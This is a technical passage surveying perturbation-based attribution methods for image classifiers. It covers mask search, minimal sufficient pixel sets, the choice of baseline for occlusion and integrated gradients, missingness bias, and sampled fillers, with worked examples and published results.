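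The third term penalises sharp edges. With λ₂ = 0.01, a jump from 0 to 1 between two neighbouring cells adds a penalty of 0.01. Spreading the same change over four equal steps adds only 4 × 0.25³ × 0.01, or about 0.0006, so the search tends toward smooth blobs. The random shifts move the image by up to three pixels relative to the mask, so a mask that works only when exactly aligned with particular pixels does badly.

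Because mask values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the method can calculate how slightly raising each cell would change the total. It starts from a centred disc just large enough to suppress the score by 99%, then takes 300 small steps to reduce the total. This requires far fewer runs than RISE, but each step needs the network's gradients, which a carmaker testing a supplier's closed network would not have.

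For a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask highlighted a spoon rather than the jar of sauce. Fong and Vedaldi then perturbed the two objects by hand and confirmed that the spoon mattered more to the score. They suspect that the training pictures for this class contain more spoons than jars, and the ones they examined seemed to support this.

### Destroying the score or preserving it

To find the smallest part of the image that preserves the score, the method instead minimises λ · Σ m(u) − f(x′). Each kept cell raises this value, and a higher probability lowers it.

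The two searches can return regions of very different sizes. In *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019) found that removing enough of an image to spoil the evidence for a class generally took fewer pixels than keeping enough to maintain it. In Dabkowski and Gal's photograph of seals, the region that had to be removed was larger than the region that had to be kept.

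Redundancy can explain both results. The smallest removal is small when a label depends on several pieces of evidence together, as "flock" depends on both sheep, because removing one piece is enough. It is large when any one piece is sufficient, as either sheep is for "sheep", because every piece must be removed.

### Masks that create their own evidence

Without the smoothness term and the shifts, the search tends to find masks that have little to do with the object. Fong and Vedaldi show two such failures on GoogLeNet, a convolutional network. For a photograph of a cup, the mask had structured swirls along the rim. For a photograph of a pole against the sky, the mask left the pole unchanged and added sharp patterns to the sky, yet the network stopped recognising the picture.

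This happens because a mask with a separate value for every pixel, or 50,176 values for a 224 × 224 mask, can lay a pattern over the photograph. Vision networks change their output in response to faint patterns computed for that purpose, called adversarial perturbations, and optimizing a mask by gradient descent is almost the same computation. Replacing pixels with a constant colour or noise makes the problem worse than blurring them does, because a constant colour or noise can produce sharp contrasts.

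Wagner and colleagues started with a blank image and searched for parts of a photograph of an agama, a kind of lizard, that would raise the probability of "limousine" when restored. The search succeeded although the photograph contained no limousine, so the mask itself had created the evidence.

A coarse mask that is enlarged and blurred before use can't form such fine patterns, and the smoothness penalty discourages any that remain. To check their masks, Fong and Vedaldi simplified them into plain shapes with hard borders and applied them to 5,000 images, filling the masked region with a constant colour, noise or blur. The class probability fell quickly with all three fillers, including the two that the search had not used. This is good evidence that the masks cover regions the network depends on, rather than regions that work with only one kind of filler.

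These defences lose detail, which matters for something like a tiny haemorrhage in a medical image. Wagner and colleagues therefore restrict the network's internal units instead. A unit may respond to the masked image only if it also responded to the original, and no more strongly. With this rule, the search for a limousine in the lizard picture failed, even though every pixel still had its own mask value.

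### Fixing the area

The penalty weights λ₁ and λ₂ are somewhat arbitrary, because a probability, an area and a degree of smoothness have no common unit. Different weights give different masks, and there is no clear way to say which is better.

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, replace the size penalty with a fixed area. The experimenter asks for the mask that keeps, say, 10% of the image and gives the highest score. Repeating this for several areas gives the smallest one that reaches a chosen threshold:

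a* = the smallest a for which f(x masked by m_a) ≥ f₀

where m_a is the best mask of area a. They call the mask at a* an extremal perturbation. It carries information about other masks too, because no smaller mask in the permitted family reaches the threshold. This holds only if the search really found the best mask at each size, which gradient descent doesn't guarantee.

The method enforces the area by sorting the mask's values and penalising their distance from a target list. For a mask of ten cells and an area of 20%, the target is eight 0s followed by two 1s. The penalty also has a weight, but the method makes it so large that its exact value hardly affects the result. To keep the mask smooth, the method expands each chosen point into a soft-edged disc, so the mask cannot contain fine patterns.

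Fong and colleagues tested areas of 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80% on VGG16. In a picture of a porcupine, keeping about 15% of the image gave a higher score than the whole photograph, and removing about 20% lowered the score as much as blurring everything. They also found that the score always rose as the mask grew towards a* for 98.45% of the ImageNet validation images. With those six areas, however, any image whose a* is 5% or 10% meets this condition automatically, because it has at most one smaller area to test.

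### Minimal sufficient pixel sets

*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) starts from a definition instead of an objective. The definition comes from the theory of actual causality, which Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed to determine whether one particular event caused another. In this theory, a cause is a minimal set of facts whose change would have prevented the outcome, possibly with some other facts held fixed. If an image contains two seals and either is enough for the label "seal", the pair is a cause, but neither seal is a cause alone.

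In *Explaining Image Classifiers*, Chockler and Halpern (2024) apply the theory to networks. Each pixel's mask value, 0 or 1, is a variable, and the outcome is whether the top label stays the same. Chockler and colleagues define an explanation as a minimal sufficient set of pixels, meaning that the pixels keep the top label on their own and no smaller subset of them does. Kelly and Chockler later adopted this basic definition.

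In the general theory, an explanation must be sufficient in every context under consideration. This definition uses only one context, the fully masked image, so Kelly and Chockler's ladybug pixels could qualify as an explanation even though adding a few more original pixels changed the label to newt. If the model already gives the fully masked image the right label, the explanation is the empty set.

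A minimal set contains nothing superfluous, but it need not be the smallest such set in the image. If one seal is large and near and the other is small and far away, each may supply a minimal set, and the two sets may differ greatly in size. Minimality is also hard to verify. Removing pixels one at a time isn't enough, because a label can vanish when one pixel is removed and return when ten more are removed, and a set of only 20 pixels has about a million subsets to check.

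Chockler and colleagues prove that finding exact explanations is intractable, and their tool ReX settles for approximate ones. The method grew out of Chockler, Kroening and Sun (2021), *Explanations for Occluded Images*, which dealt with photographs where something hides part of the object. ReX works as follows:

1. Divide the image at random into four rectangles and test every combination of them against the baseline.
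2. Give each rectangle a responsibility of 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest sufficient combination that contains it. A rectangle that is enough alone gets 1, and two that need each other get ½ each.
3. Divide the rectangles with high responsibility again, keeping any partner they need visible, until the pieces contain fewer than ten pixels.
4. Repeat with new random divisions, average the results and rank the pixels.
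5. Restore pixels in that order until the original label returns.

The final sets averaged 3% to 5% of the image. ReX needs only the network's top label, not its gradients, so it works on a network whose internals are hidden. It assumes that important pixels lie inside important rectangles, which could be false when the evidence is scattered.

### Several answers for one image

In a photograph of a bus partly hidden by a person, the rear tyre alone was enough for ResNet50 to classify the image as "bus". ReX also found a second sufficient set around the front tyre, but it worked only with a sliver of the rear tyre included. Reporting either set would be correct, but a reader who saw only one could easily conclude that the network ignores the other tyre.

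Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, prove that an image of n pixels can have up to (n choose n/2) minimal sufficient sets, with n/2 rounded down. Their example is a classifier that checks whether at least half of the pixels are green. In an entirely green image, any half of the pixels is a minimal sufficient set. A four-pixel image therefore has 6 such sets, and a 7 × 7 image has about 6 × 10^13.

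Real images have fewer sets that share no pixels, but usually more than one. The 2023 paper's tool, MultEX, moves a circular window over a ReX map, reveals only what lies inside and trims any region that produces the right label. These are the counts for ResNet50 on 3,923 ImageNet photographs:

| Non-overlapping sufficient sets found | Same top label | Same label, at least 90% of original confidence |
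|---|---|---|
| 1 | 333 | 2,052 |
| 2 | 688 | 1,216 |
| 3 | 1,048 | 489 |
| 4 or more | 1,854 | 166 |

92% of the photographs had more than one set under the loose criterion, and 48% did under the strict one. The gap is expected because a ReX set can have very low confidence, as *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) also notes. Even under the strict criterion, a single sufficient region seems to be only one of several for about half of the images. The true numbers may be higher because MultEX doesn't search exhaustively.

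Extra sets can also reveal errors. In a picture of a tennis player, the model predicted "racket" with a confidence of about 0.23 from each of two sets containing parts of the racket. It predicted "racket" with a confidence of 0.25 from a third set, which contained part of the player's shorts and no racket. A tool that stopped at the first set might have shown only the racket, giving the user no reason to suspect an error.

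### Confidence without recognisable content

In *Overinterpretation Reveals Image Classification Model Pathologies*, Carter, Jain, Mueller and Gifford (2021) found sufficient sets of pixels that people could not interpret. Their networks remained confident on images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 × 32 pixel pictures, after the search had masked 95% of each image. People could not make out the object in the remaining 51 or so pixels. On ImageNet, pixels near the border of the picture were often sufficient for a confident classification. Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, meaning that the model finds more evidence for a class than the visible content seems to justify.

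They regard it as a real fault because, unlike an adversarial perturbation, a sufficient set consists of unaltered pixels from the photograph. New networks trained only on such pixel sets also reached high accuracy on test images reduced in the same way. The patterns in these pixels therefore seem to be real regularities of the dataset, which a network can learn without learning much about the objects. Such a network would do well on the benchmark but might fail wherever those regularities are absent.

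The confidence may also be an effect of the masking. A network trained on whole photographs has never processed 51 pixels on a blank field, and its probabilities must add up to 1 for any input. Fong and Vedaldi make a similar point about mask artefacts, which occur in images that the network would almost never receive in normal use. The search also selects the most effective set of pixels from a vast number of candidates. Covering one part of a photograph does leave the other pixels unchanged, which is why Chockler and colleagues defend masked photographs as perfectly valid images, but these images are still unfamiliar to the network.

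The retraining result weakens this second reading without ruling it out. A network that had seen the whole picture chose which pixels to keep, so a new network could learn about the class from their positions as well as their colours. Both readings may be partly right, since the pixels could be predictive while the near-certainty comes from the blank surroundings. Ordinary photographs offer a more direct test. If the network relies on shorts to detect rackets, it should give "racket" a higher score for people in tennis shorts who have no racket. If the score isn't higher, the shorts mattered only in the masked image.

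### Mask search in 2026

*CIGMA* (Maliha and Hougen, 2026) uses mask search to find and remove the attention heads in a transformer that respond to backgrounds. Attention heads are the parallel units that make up an attention layer. The method optimises a 32 × 32 mask for 250 steps, with penalties for size and roughness much like those used in 2017, but it tries to preserve the probabilities of all classes rather than just one. It then keeps the top 35% of pixels as the "foreground" and replaces the rest with the image's mean colour.

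Next, it measures how much the probabilities change when the baseline replaces the foreground (F) and when it replaces the background (B). The background's share of the influence is B / (F + B). Finally, it switches off each head in turn, records how much B falls, and removes the 16 heads with the largest drops.

On three datasets of small images and three vision-language models, *CIGMA* reports accuracy gains of 7.6 to 24.8 percentage points and a drop of 79.5% to 88.1% in background reliance (B). The drop in B needs careful interpretation because the method counts whatever region preserves the model's output as "foreground". If a classifier detects polar bears by the snow, the mask would keep the snow as foreground. The mask search also minimises nearly the same change that the method later reports as B, so the search itself partly accounts for a low B.

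Results on Waterbirds are more convincing, because accuracy doesn't depend on the masks. This dataset places land and water birds on matching or mismatched backgrounds. For InternVL2-26B, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 68.9% to 86.2%. Maliha and Hougen found that the details of the mask had little effect on accuracy. Keeping 25% or 45% of the pixels, or using a blurred baseline, gave average accuracies between 94.6% and 95.5%, against 95.4% for the default. Because accuracy changes so little with these choices, it is weak evidence that a particular mask is right.

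The other study, *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), examines where a search should start in images divided into about 64 regions. The standard greedy method repeatedly restores the region that helps most, and needs about 4,100 runs to rank them all. It can go wrong at the first step. In the "flock" example, neither sheep helps when restored alone to a blank image, so the method has no basis for choosing a sheep over the sky.

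Gu and colleagues propose two remedies. CoPAIR merges the regions into larger groups and tests the most promising groups in pairs. TRACE fixes the number of regions, k, and draws random sets of that size. It keeps the sets with the best scores, makes their regions more likely to be drawn in the next round, and returns the best set from all rounds. A greedy ranking can start from either result.

On images that CLIP ViT-L/14 classified correctly, starting from TRACE raised the average score during restoration from 0.843 to 0.868 and took fewer runs in total. The gain was smaller on ResNet-101 (0.841 to 0.848), where CoPAIR made the result very slightly worse. Removing regions in the new order also lowered the score less effectively on that network, with the average during removal rising from 0.130 to 0.142 (lower is better). TRACE looks for regions that are sufficient together, and when the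 evidence is redundant, those aren't the best ones to remove.

TRACE also corrected wrong answers to yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. Showing the model only the selected regions corrected 255 of 270 errors (94.4%) by Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 288 of 300 (96%) by LLaVA-1.5-7B. Two gradient-based methods, which could try a series of masks for each picture, corrected 68% to 73%. These results mainly show that a correcting mask exists and that TRACE can find it. Because there are only two possible answers and the search is aimed at the right one, some masks may succeed by hiding whatever misled the model, and others by making the picture so strange that the answer flips.

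## Replacing a region with a fixed colour, noise or blur

The simplest baselines replace a region with a single colour, random noise or a blurred copy of its original content. They need no second model and very little computation, but they introduce artefacts, and the network may respond to these as well as to the loss of the region.

### What each filler removes, leaves and adds

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested eleven fixed baselines on ImageNet classifiers. The table covers the main ones, along with blur.

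| Baseline | Removes | Leaves | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, grey or white | Colour, texture and shapes | The outline of the mask | A flat shape with sharp edges |
| Mean or median colour of the dataset | The same | The outline of the mask | A flat shape, usually with less contrast |
| Mean colour of the image | Texture and shapes | The overall tint, such as the green of a meadow | A flat shape that blends in better |
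| Random colour | Colour, texture and shapes | The outline of the mask | A colour that may itself be evidence, and results that vary from draw to draw |
| Random noise | Colour, texture and shapes | The outline of the mask | Speckle that photographs rarely contain |
| Shuffled pixels | Shapes and texture | The mix of colours | Speckle in the image's own colours |
| Blur | Edges and fine detail | Colours and rough shapes | A smudge |

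The outline of the replaced region matters because a mask cut closely around a bird leaves a bird-shaped hole. The edges of the hole also add fine detail that was not in the photograph. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) warn in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* that such artefacts can push an image outside the model's training distribution and make the model's output arbitrary.

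Blur is the least intrusive option, but how much it removes depends on the region. It turns narrow black and white stripes into an even grey. It barely changes a clear blue sky, so blurring the sky would lower the score very little even if the network relied heavily on the colour blue.

Picard and colleagues measured how far each baseline lowered the network's logits and how far the network's internal representation of the altered image lay from that of any ordinary image. A good baseline would lower the logits a lot while keeping the representation close to that of an ordinary image. None did both, because the baselines that removed more information also produced stranger images.

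### The baseline in a linear model

The choice of colour matters even for the simplest possible model. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of pixel brightnesses, which run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Replacing a pixel of brightness x and weight w with a baseline b lowers the score by

w(x − b)

Take a dark pixel P with w = 2 and x = 0.1, and a bright pixel Q with w = 1 and x = 0.9:

| Baseline | Effect of P | Effect of Q |
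|---|---|---|
| Black (b = 0) | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Mid-grey (b = 0.5) | −0.8 | 0.4 |
| White (b = 1) | −1.8 | −0.1 |

Q affects the class score 4.5 times as much as P when the baseline is black. With a white baseline, P's effect is 18 times as large as Q's, and both lower the score. All six numbers are correct, but they measure different things. P raises the score slightly compared with a black pixel and lowers it a lot compared with a white one.

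If the baseline happened to be 0.1, P would get exactly zero despite its larger weight, like the black gap in the handwritten 4.

Replacing the pixel with random noise doesn't avoid this. Drawing b evenly from 0 to 1 and averaging over many draws gives w(x − 0.5), the same result as mid-grey. Adding noise to the pixel instead of replacing it measures something different again. If the noise is spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in a case that Picard and colleagues analyse, it raises the score by w/2 on average, which is 1 for P and 0.5 for Q, however bright they are.

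A baseline of 0 in the code may not be black, because many networks rescale their inputs. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (Tan, 2022) used handwritten digits with pixel values from −0.42 (black) to 2.82, so 0 was a dark grey. To see how this affects the result, suppose someone adds 0.5 to every pixel and adjusts the network's first layer to compensate. P becomes 0.6 and black becomes 0.5, so P's effect against black is still 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. Against a baseline of 0, its effect is now 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, although the network gives the same outputs as before.

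### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients builds the baseline into a formula for every pixel at once. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed it to fix a weakness of plain gradients, which measure how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly. Once a network is confident, small changes even to pixels it depends on often have almost no effect on the score.

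Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Baseline Computation for Attribution Methods Based on Interpolated Inputs*, use a function of one input, x, to show how a gradient can miss an input's influence. The function rises steadily from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so x appears to have no influence when judged by the gradient, even though increasing x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

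Integrated gradients instead starts at a baseline image and fades in the photograph, recording the slopes along the way. Pixel i gets

IG_i = (x_i − b_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (b + α(x − b)) dα

where α runs from 0 (only the baseline) to 1 (only the photograph). The integral is the average slope along this path, and the first factor is how far the pixel travelled. In the one-input example with baseline 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, the distance is 2, and the result is 1, as it should be. With a baseline of 1, the whole path is flat and the result is 0.

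In a linear model the slope is always w, so the formula reduces to w(x − b), which is also the result of replacing the pixel. For any differentiable network, the values it gives for all the pixels add up to f(x) − f(b), a property called completeness. A computer has to approximate the integral with a limited number of steps, and if the sum is far from f(x) − f(b), the calculation needs more steps.

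Sundararajan and colleagues also recommend a baseline with a score near zero because, by completeness, the attribution values then add up to roughly the whole score. They suggest a black image, which people also read as the absence of any object. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) objects that black images and pure noise are both outliers for most trained models, so explanations that use them as baselines may have little meaning.

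The problem with P also arises in deep networks because of the factor (x_i − b_i). The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that a black baseline gives a black camera no importance. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows the same effect for a killer whale, using the network Inception V4. It also describes a medical model that takes blood sugar as an input. If a patient's blood sugar is 0, a baseline of 0 gives it no importance, even though that level would be fatal.

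### Alternatives to black

Sturmfels and colleagues compared several other baselines for integrated gradients, and each one has a drawback:

- The maximum-distance baseline moves every pixel to the far end of its range, so 0.1 becomes 1 and 0.7 becomes 0. No pixel equals its baseline, but the result is a crude negative of the photograph, with the object's outline still visible.
- A blurred copy gives little importance to pixels that resemble their neighbours, and so favours edges and texture.
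- With random noise, some pixels match their baseline by chance and get almost nothing. Averaging the maps from many draws evens this out.
- Real photographs from the training set are another source of baselines to average over, a method called expected gradients. Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, point out that it does not force any one colour to be unimportant. It needs more samples than a single baseline to settle on stable values.

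That advantage requires a nonlinear network. In the linear model, averaging over photographs gives w times the difference between the pixel's brightness and the average brightness, so a pixel of average brightness still gets zero.

Sturmfels and colleagues compared the resulting maps on 1,000 correctly classified photographs. They removed the pixels that each map ranked highest and tracked the logit of the correct class. Training photographs and uniform noise beat most other baselines. Blur did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them, which suggests that a baseline's score depends partly on how closely it resembles the test's filler. The researchers declined to name a best baseline.

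More recent results are just as sensitive. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports how three versions of the method scored on 500 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-18, using a measure called DiffID, where higher is better:

| Method | Zero | Mean colour | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| GIG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
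| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

The spectral version scores more than twice as high as the original with a zero baseline, but only 0.01 higher with blur. Someone who tested only the default would credit the new path with an improvement that the original can mostly get from a different baseline.

### Missingness bias

Strange images are not a problem in the linear example, but they are for deep networks. In the best-known study of this problem, *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) removed 16 × 16 pixel patches from 10,000 ImageNet photographs and compared two networks. They blacked out the patches for the convolutional ResNet-50. For ViT-S, a small vision transformer, they dropped the corresponding tokens, so the later layers never received those patches.

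One example uses a photograph of a flatworm with the most relevant patches, the least relevant patches or a random selection blacked out. ResNet-50 labelled the three versions "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" and "cliff dwelling", while ViT-S answered "flatworm" twice and "sea slug" once. A photograph covered in black squares looks somewhat like a crossword, so ResNet-50 seems to have classified the pattern of the mask.

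The same thing happened across the dataset:

- **Overall predictions.** ImageNet's classes are about equally common, so the predictions should be too. After Jain and colleagues blacked out a random half of each image, ResNet-50's predictions piled up on a few classes, including maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Those of ViT-S stayed roughly even.
- **Changed labels.** ResNet-50 soon changed its label even when they removed the least relevant patches first, while ViT-S usually kept its label after losing large parts of the image.
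- **Related answers.** When a label did change, they measured how close the new one was to the old one in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. With a quarter of the image gone, ResNet-50's new labels were mostly unrelated to the original, while those of ViT-S were still related.

If removing background flips the label about as readily as removing the object, a flipped label is weak evidence that the model relied on the object. The problem also affects more ordinary probes. Jain and colleagues hid the people in photographs with several labelled objects and checked the predicted labels for everything else. Those labels changed more in ResNet-50 than in ViT-S.

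They then tested how this affects LIME. They made maps with eight baseline colours, setting red, green and blue each to its minimum or maximum, and compared the top-ranked patches for all 28 pairs of colours. They measured agreement as the number of patches on both lists divided by the number on at least one. ResNet-50's maps agreed little more than random ones. Two random lists of 20 patches out of 196 share only about two patches. The ViT-S maps always agreed, but only because the masked patches were dropped as tokens instead of being filled with a colour.

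A second, more informative test removed the highest-ranked patches according to four LIME maps: the network's own, one from a copy trained with a different random seed, one from the other architecture and a random one. For ViT-S, removing patches ranked by its own map changed the label fastest. For ResNet-50, all four maps worked about equally well. Masks found by a version of Fong and Vedaldi's search did no better than random ones on ResNet-50 either.

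Changing the filler helped only a little. The mean colour, a random colour for each image and a random colour for each pixel all gave results similar to black. Blur reduced the bias, but people could still roughly identify the object in a completely blurred photograph, so some of the improvement probably comes from blur removing less information. Very large patches caused less bias than small ones, and superpixels still caused a lot of bias.

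The main comparison changes both the architecture and the method of removal. Jain and colleagues separated the two by also blacking out patches for ViT-S. This biased ViT-S much less than it biased ResNet-50, though more than dropping tokens did. Some of the advantage therefore comes from the transformer, and an experimenter can't give a convolutional network that part by choosing a better colour.

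### Retraining with masked images

Jain and colleagues also retrained both networks with a random half of the patches removed from each training image. This greatly reduced the bias in ResNet-50, whose own LIME map then beat the other three, but barely changed ViT-S.

Retraining has the same drawback as the fine-tuning for ViT Shapley: the probe then describes the new network, not the original.

A retrained network may also learn from the position of the masked pixels, as in the retraining test for overinterpretation. Gevaert and colleagues raise this concern about ROAR, which removes the pixels that an attribution map ranks highest and then retrains the network on the remaining pixels. Jain and colleagues chose their patches at random, so their masks contained no such clue.

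### What later work has found

Blacking out parts of an image can also make a transformer misclassify it. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) fine-tuned a ViT on brain scans. It correctly classified one scan as "tumor", but switched to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant patches and left the tumour visible.

They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on intact and masked images. This can overstate the bias, because random masking sometimes hides the tumour, and a sound model should then predict "healthy" more often. However, the shift in predictions persisted when they avoided masking the central patches, where the tumour was most likely to be.

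Their remedy leaves the network alone and corrects its logits z with a linear formula,

R(z) = Wz + c

They fit the numbers in W and c on pairs of intact and masked images, so that the corrected output for the masked image matches the model's label for the intact one. With two classes, W and c contain only six numbers in total. The bias gets worse as more of the image is masked, so they recommend fitting a separate correction for each masked fraction.

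The correction consistently reduced the bias and often did as well as retraining or attention masking, which stops the other tokens from using information from the removed patches. It also improved LIME and SHAP maps of the brain scans. Replacing black with the mean colour gave inconsistent results. The success of such a simple correction suggests that much of the bias is a regular shift in the outputs, which people can reduce without retraining the model.

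The correction is always fitted to predict the intact image's label, even when the mask has removed the evidence for that label. It can therefore suppress some of the changes that a probe is supposed to detect, although it has too few parameters to do this separately for each image.

Picard and colleagues confirmed the problem more directly by giving ResNet50V2, a convolutional network, images that contained only a baseline. For several of the eight baselines they tried, the network predicted a class with high confidence, so baselines meant to represent missing content acted as evidence for a class. They also found that changing the baseline changes how attribution methods rank.

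### A blurred patch mistaken for the target

A filler can also resemble an object the model responds to. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus and colleagues (2017) studied networks trained to play video games. They avoided grey squares because a network might respond to one as if it were part of a grey object. Instead, they blurred a small spot, which they described as adding uncertainty about what was there, and recorded how the outputs changed.

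*Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to networks that control simulated robot arms from camera images. Some of the networks responded to the blurred spot as if it were a second target. This changed their outputs, so the map could mark a patch of empty background as important.

Dai and colleagues replaced the blur with a patch cut from an average image, made by averaging many frames from the robot's normal operation. The patch approximates the network's average input at that spot. The false marks largely disappeared, and the average image also worked better than black as a baseline for integrated gradients, though they judged this mainly by looking at the maps.

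Filling the region from an average of many frames suits a scene that changes little between frames, because the average still looks like the table and background. Averaging thousands of unrelated photographs would produce a blur close to a flat colour.

### Baselines tuned to give a uniform output

Another approach is to use the network's output to judge whether an image is empty. A classifier with no evidence should presumably give every class the same probability, which is 0.001 for 1,000 classes. Lerma and Lucas found that the network VGG19, when shown a black image, instead gave "matchstick" a probability of 0.076, "nematode" 0.057 and "digital clock" 0.03.

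They therefore adjusted the black image to minimise

λ · (largest gap between an output probability and 0.001) + (1 − λ) · (mean squared change in the pixels)

with λ = 0.9. The second term keeps the image close to black. The result still looked black, with pixel values between −5 and 5.25 on a scale of 0 to 255, but the probabilities now ranged only from 0.0001 to 0.0036. In the one photograph they tested, the heat maps hardly changed. A baseline can thus be far from neutral without doing much damage to a particular map, at least for their method, which is a relative of integrated gradients.

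Tan drops the requirement to stay near black and looks for the image with the highest entropy,

H = −Σ p_c · log p_c

where p_c is the probability of class c. Entropy is highest when all the probabilities are equal. Tan tested the idea on artificial tables of data in which only certain columns determined the label, so the correct explanation was known. Integrated gradients came closest to it when the baseline was near the point of highest entropy. On handwritten digits, where the reference was only a blend of several methods' maps, the pattern was similar but less exact. A zero baseline worked well for networks whose entropy happened to peak near zero, and less well for the others.

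Equal probabilities can also mean that the evidence is balanced. A classifier with only the classes "cat" and "dog" might give each a probability of 0.5 for a blank image, and do the same for a photograph of a cat and a dog. With two classes, every image on the decision boundary, where the model switches from one label to the other, has maximum entropy. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) samples points on this boundary and picks the best baseline for each input. The resulting map explains what moves the model from balanced evidence towards one class, rather than what the image adds compared with no evidence.

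Sundararajan and colleagues had already warned that a microscope photograph isn't a sensible baseline just because an adversarial perturbation can bring its "elephant" score to zero. Lerma and Lucas's adjustment is also tiny and carefully computed, so their image may be neutral only if left unchanged. Integrated gradients, however, blends it with a photograph, and an occlusion test would use only pieces of it.

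Picard and colleagues search for an image that brings the inputs to the network's final layer as close to zero as possible, so that almost no information about the image reaches the class scores. To make it look less artificial, they give it the same balance of coarse and fine detail as the average training image. These images removed information more effectively than the fixed baselines while staying closer to ordinary images. They looked very different for each of nine networks, which is a good reason to doubt that any one colour could be neutral for all of them.

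*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) computes a separate baseline image for each photograph instead of using a predetermined one. It changes the photograph in small steps so that the model's predictions move along a shortest path towards equal probabilities, and the image at the end of the path serves as the baseline. The method penalises rough changes, much as the mask searches do, and adds up the gradients along the path. Across six ImageNet networks, it clearly improved one score for attribution maps and was competitive on the others.

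## Replacing a region with sampled or generated content

Flat colours, noise and blur all produce images that a network rarely received in training. An experimenter can instead fill the region with something that might plausibly have been there, such as grass where a cow stood. Many fillings are usually plausible, so the experimenter averages the score over them:

v = E[f(x with z in place of region R)], with z drawn from q

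Here z is one filling, q is the distribution the fillings come from, and f is the score. The region's effect is f(x) − v. In practice, the average uses a few random draws.

### Marginal and conditional sampling

Marginal sampling fills a region without using the rest of the image. For example, it can copy the same area from randomly chosen photographs, so it could replace part of a lawn with part of a kitchen. Conditional sampling draws content that fits the surroundings, so it would usually fill the same region with grass.

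The argument for conditional sampling is that it keeps the altered image close to real ones. If the score drops when a piece of kitchen replaces part of a lawn, the cause may be that the picture is strange rather than the loss of what was replaced. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) argue in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* that a classifier's behaviour on such inputs is ill-defined, so explanations that rely on them are unsatisfactory.

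The case for marginal sampling is that it isolates what the model itself uses. A conditional sampler contains knowledge about which things occur together, and that knowledge gets into the map. Suppose a classifier ignores dogs completely and gives "husky" 0.9 if the background is snowy and 0.2 if it isn't. Snow appears in 10% of all photographs but in 60% of those with huskies. For a husky on snow, the two kinds of sampling give:

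| Effect on the "husky" score | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the background | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Removing the dog | 0 | 0 |
| Adding the dog when nothing else is visible | 0 | 0.35 |
| Shapley value of the background | 0.63 | 0.455 |
| Shapley value of the dog | 0 | 0.175 |

The dog gets a positive Shapley value under conditional sampling because a visible husky makes the sampler fill in snow more often, and the classifier responds to the snow. Removing one region at a time avoids this error, since the model's output stays the same whatever fills a region it ignores. But this method can still understate the importance of a region the model uses, as it does with the background here.

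Both columns are correct. The conditional column measures how much information a region gives about the score, given how photographs usually look. The marginal column is better for finding which pixels the network relies on in this example, but only because the imaginary classifier behaves sensibly on any combination of dog and background, which real networks may not do.

### Prediction difference analysis

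Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, applied both kinds of sampling to image networks. Their method, prediction difference analysis, slides a 10 × 10 pixel window over the image, tries ten fillings at each position and averages the class probability. It then compares the odds, p/(1 − p), before and after:

weight of evidence = log₂(odds with the original content) − log₂(average-based odds without it)

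If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the odds fall from 9:1 to 1:1 and the weight of evidence is about 3.2. Each pixel gets the average over the windows that covered it, as in occlusion. A 224 × 224 image with a step of one pixel requires about 460,000 runs, and Zintgraf and colleagues needed 20 to 70 minutes per image, depending on the network.

For marginal sampling, Zintgraf and colleagues copied the window's content from the same place in other images. For conditional sampling, they fitted a multivariate normal distribution to 14 × 14 patches and drew the inner 10 × 10 pixels given the border. With conditional sampling, a pixel counts as important only if it matters to the class and is hard to predict from its neighbours. In a picture of a saxophone, marginal sampling marked pixels that were easy to predict from their surroundings, while the conditional map stayed closer to the object.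 They preferred the conditional maps but judged them by eye, and a map that looks tidier to a person isn't necessarily closer to what the network does.

Their conditional fillings were also not very realistic. In *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers*, Yi, Kim and colleagues (2020) found a photograph of a ptarmigan, a kind of grouse, where normally distributed fillings lowered the class probability from 0.44 to 0.16 when placed in the background, but only to 0.19 when placed over the bird. A map made this way could not separate the bird from the background.

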